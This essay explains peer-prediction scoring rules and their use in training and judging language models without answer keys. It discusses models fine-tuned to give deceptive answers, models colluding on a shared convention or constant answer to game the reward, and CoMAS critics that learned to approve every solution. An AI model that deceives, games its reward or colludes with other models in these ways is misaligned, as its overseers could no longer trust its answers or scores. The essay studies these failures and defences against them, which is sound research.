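The honest buyer's expected score is 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46, or −0.69. A false report of "good" has an expected score of 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29, or −0.75. The honest report scores higher because the logarithmic score is highest, on average, when the forecast matches the buyer's real expectations.

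The same rule can fix the problem in the example with X and Y. Suppose the operator knows that when one model answers X, the other answers Y 80 per cent of the time, and that this rises to 95 per cent when the first model answers Y. A policy that expects the other model to answer Y with probability 0.8 then scores −0.50 on average for saying X and −0.64 for saying Y.

Peer prediction needs only one question, but the operator must know the probabilities, the raters must accept them, and the raters' experiences must be independent once the product's quality is fixed. A developer without an answer key rarely knows how often a model that has found the right answer will be compared with reference models that haven't.

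Honesty is also only one equilibrium. If every buyer always reports "good", each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, which is better than the −0.63 that honest buyers average. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the comparison rater at random after the reports are in, which makes collusion harder.

They also discuss "Yes-Men", who have their own opinion and separate information about what the boss will say. No scoring rule of this kind can recover the opinion alone. A language model may pose the same problem if it has learned both the correct answer to a question and the popular mistake.

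### Subtracting the agreement found between different questions

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) presents a rule that doesn't need the probabilities. It is designed for yes-or-no tasks, such as checking images for adult content, where a lazy worker can approve everything. The rule uses each worker's answers to other questions to estimate how often two workers would agree without looking at the image.

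For a question that two workers share, the reward is R = A − B. A is 1 if their answers match and 0 otherwise. If x is the share of "yes" answers that one worker gives on a set of other questions, and y is the share that the second worker gives on a different set, then

B = xy + (1 − x)(1 − y).

Suppose the true answer is "yes" for 90 per cent of questions, and each worker judges 80 per cent of questions correctly. An honest worker then says "yes" 74 per cent of the time. The table shows average values.

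| Behaviour | Matching, A | Expected agreement, B | Reward, A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.680 | 0.615 | +0.065 |
| One always says "yes", the other is honest | 0.740 | 0.740 | 0 |
| Both always say "yes" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One reverses every answer, the other is honest | 0.320 | 0.385 | −0.065 |
| Both reverse every answer | 0.680 | 0.615 | +0.065 |

With a plain matching reward, a worker paired with an honest partner earns 0.74 by always answering "yes" and 0.68 by answering honestly. With the subtraction, honesty earns more. Dasgupta and Ghosh acknowledge that the subtraction can't distinguish two honest workers from two who reverse every answer, but they consider such reversal unnatural and risky.

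The rule assumes that workers are right more than half the time and that their mistakes are independent given the true answer. The questions must also look alike in advance, so that workers can't choose to put less effort into some of them. The smallest version needs three questions, one that both workers answer and one more for each of them.

Later rules handle more than two possible answers. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), *correlated agreement* needs only two participants and two questions, but the designer must know which pairs of answers tend to occur together. The rule in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) rewards agreement on "bonus" questions, subtracts reward for agreement across "penalty" questions and shuffles the question order so that participants can't coordinate.

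### What the subtraction would do in training

The simplest form of the rule, in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022), adds 1 if two answers to the same question match and subtracts 1 if one participant's answer matches the other's answer to a different question. A developer could use this directly as the reward in GRPO.

Suppose a reference model has collapsed and answers 0 to everything, while the policy answers 0, 0, 15 and 15. Plain matching gives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the update pushes the policy towards 0. With the subtraction, each 0 gains 1 for matching on this problem and loses 1 for matching on another, so all four rewards are 0 and the policy doesn't change. The rule would stop a collapsed reference model from spreading its constant answer, but it wouldn't teach that model anything.

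On open mathematics problems, the subtraction protects against constant answers but not against shared misconceptions such as Y. Numerical answers differ from problem to problem, so Y rarely matches the reference's answer to another problem, and the amount subtracted is close to zero. The policy would still earn about 0.8 for Y and 0.2 for X.

### Paying language models to judge honestly

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies a related rule to language models that act as judges. A generator model writes an answer, and several judges built on different base models each label it correct or incorrect. The paper argues that rewarding a generator and a single judge for agreeing can lead both to support a false answer.

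The judges instead earn a reward based on how their verdicts compare on at least four questions, split in half. For each half, a two-by-two table counts how often two judges both said "correct", both said "incorrect", or disagreed in each direction. The reward is the product of the two tables' determinants.

If two judges both approve five answers, both reject three and disagree once each way, the determinant is 5 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 14. If both halves have these counts, the reward is 14 × 14 = 196. A judge that approves everything leaves a row of zeros, so the determinant and the reward are 0. But if a judge reverses every verdict, each determinant becomes −14 and the reward is still 196. The method limits this risk by keeping each judge close to its starting behaviour.

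The procedure adjusts the models' probabilities without fine-tuning them. The paper reports gains of more than 10 per cent in factual accuracy over existing methods on tests including MMLU and GPQA. However, the generator is rewarded for matching the judges' majority verdict. The judges' rewards discourage lazy or strategic judging, but if most judges honestly make the same mistake, the generator is still rewarded for matching it.

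### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, extend peer prediction to long written answers, where there is no short final answer to match. A separate model, which they call the expert, scores the participants. Here it is simply the scoring model. If A_s is the answer being scored, A_t is another participant's answer and j is a scoring model, the score is

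S_s = Σ_t Σ_j [log Pr_j(A_t | A_s) − log Pr_j(A_t)].

The scoring model reads three earlier questions with both participants' answers, then the new question with answer A_s. The program computes the probability that the scoring model gives to the exact text of A_t, both with and without A_s. If seeing A_s raises this probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward for A_s is ln 4, or about 1.39. If A_s makes no difference, the reward is 0, and if it lowers the probability to 0.05, the reward is about −0.69.

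A model that always gives the same answer earns about 0, because a scoring model that has seen the earlier answers can predict the next one without help. A popular mistake also earns less if the scoring model can predict it from the question alone. Qiu and colleagues add that an informed participant can help predict a less informed one's answers, since someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

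The first theorem shows that if all the models share the same prior beliefs about one another's answers, honest answering is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. A second theorem drops that condition but needs many participants and many scoring models. For four-option questions, if the constants that measure how far beliefs vary add up to 2, its formula requires about 280 participants and 280 scoring models to keep the gain from lying below 0.5 with 95 per cent confidence. The training experiment used four participants and one scoring model. Neither theorem covers collusion, and "honest" means that a model reports its own answer, which may be wrong.

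### The training result

Qiu and colleagues tested whether the score could repair a model that had learned to deceive:

1. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy.
2. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one with instructions to deceive, answered questions from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects. Each question required a written answer.
3. SmolLM-135M, a model about 60 times smaller, scored the answers.
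4. The damaged model trained on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the preferred answer in each pair.

The training recovered most of the lost accuracy and did better than training on the verdicts of a judge model with either 135 million or 7 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues show the accuracies only in a chart.

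This differs from teaching a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. The preferred answers seem to come mainly from honest copies of the original model, so the damaged model may have been relearning its old behaviour. Qiu and colleagues also report that the same training hardly affected an undamaged Llama. By contrast, undamaged policies improved by several points in the agreement-reward experiments.

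### Smaller scoring models

Language-model judges generally improve with size, but peer prediction often doesn't. Qiu and colleagues measured how well each method's scores correlated with whether answers were correct, using participant models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of the scoring model | Peer prediction | Asking the model to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
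| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction works best here with a scoring model of 0.5 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model scores wrong answers higher than right ones, so training on its scores would probably make the policy worse. Qiu and colleagues explain that a capable scoring model can work out most of an answer by itself, so another participant's answer helps it little, while a weak model depends on that answer. This explains scores near zero, but it explains negative scores less clearly.

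The correlations are low for both methods, partly because one of the two quantities has only two values, right or wrong. The 7-billion-parameter judge still had the highest correlation, so peer prediction is mainly useful when the only models a developer trusts are very small.

Small scoring models were also good at separating honest from deceptive answers. Qiu and colleagues report that judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction worked when the size gap was over 100 times. But its accuracy didn't rise steadily with the gap. When one copy of Qwen2.5-3B answered honestly and another deceptively, a 360-million-parameter scorer scored the honest copy higher on 80 per cent of questions. A 7B scorer did equally well with copies of the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B (81 per cent), and a 3B scorer scored the honest copy of Qwen2.5-7B higher only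 44 per cent of the time.

The method's usefulness also depends on the subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method therefore works best where answer keys are easiest to obtain. Scoring two models on the full set of questions also takes 20 to 80 hours of computing on a graphics processor, compared with 10 to 30 for a judge scoring one.

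### Drifting into a shared convention

Joint training also adds the risk that two models rewarding each other will settle on a convention, a habit that makes their answers match without making them correct. A convention can be a single constant answer or vary with the question.

Suppose two models both learn to answer problems they can't solve with the last number in the text. Their answers always match and differ between problems, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's deduction is near zero and each model scores about 1. Two honest models that are each right 70 per cent of the time, with independent errors and scattered wrong answers, would score only about 0.49. The rule fails because it assumes the models' answers are independent given the truth, and these models share another cue. Qiu and colleagues' score would penalise this habit if the scoring model could also spot the last number, but it would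 still reward a shared habit that the scoring model couldn't predict.

Some shared conventions produce wrong answers without lowering the reward under any of these rules. If two models both add 1 to every numerical answer, they agree as often as before, and each answer predicts the other just as well. Models that start out answering honestly are unlikely to learn this in training, because the first to change would lose its reward. They are more likely to develop a shared convention from a cue that both already rely on when unsure.

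Experiments have produced simple versions of this behaviour. In CoMAS, critics rewarded for being consistent with each other learned to approve every solution. Qiu and colleagues varied how many of four Llama-3.1-8B participants gave deceptive answers. When Mistral-7B was the scoring model, a single deceptive participant scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three scored higher. When SmolLM-360M was the scoring model, honest participants usually scored higher, though results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The participants followed fixed instructions, so the experiment shows that the score can reward a shared falsehood, but not that training leads to one.

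The pairs that Yang and colleagues trained jointly still often disagreed at the end, so they showed no sign of a convention covering most problems. But those runs were short, and a convention limited to hard problems might not show up in the average. A developer could check for one by comparing the policy's answers with those of a model that took no part in the training. If the policy's agreement with its partner rises but its agreement with the outside model doesn't, the pair may be learning a convention.

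Dasgupta and Ghosh offer a partial safeguard. If some raters always answer honestly and are right more than half the time, even a small chance of being compared with one of them makes honest work pay more than always giving the same answer. In the example above, if 5 per cent of comparisons are with an honest rater of equal skill and the rest are with raters who always say "yes", a worker who answers honestly earns about 0.003 per question and a worker who always says "yes" earns 0. Under plain matching, the operator would have to identify the honest raters and pay extra for agreeing with them, and that extra payment would double each time the honest raters' share halved.

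For language models, a few problems with known answers could take the place of the honest raters. But the proof assumes that participants maximise their average reward, and noise in a training run could easily hide a margin of 0.003.
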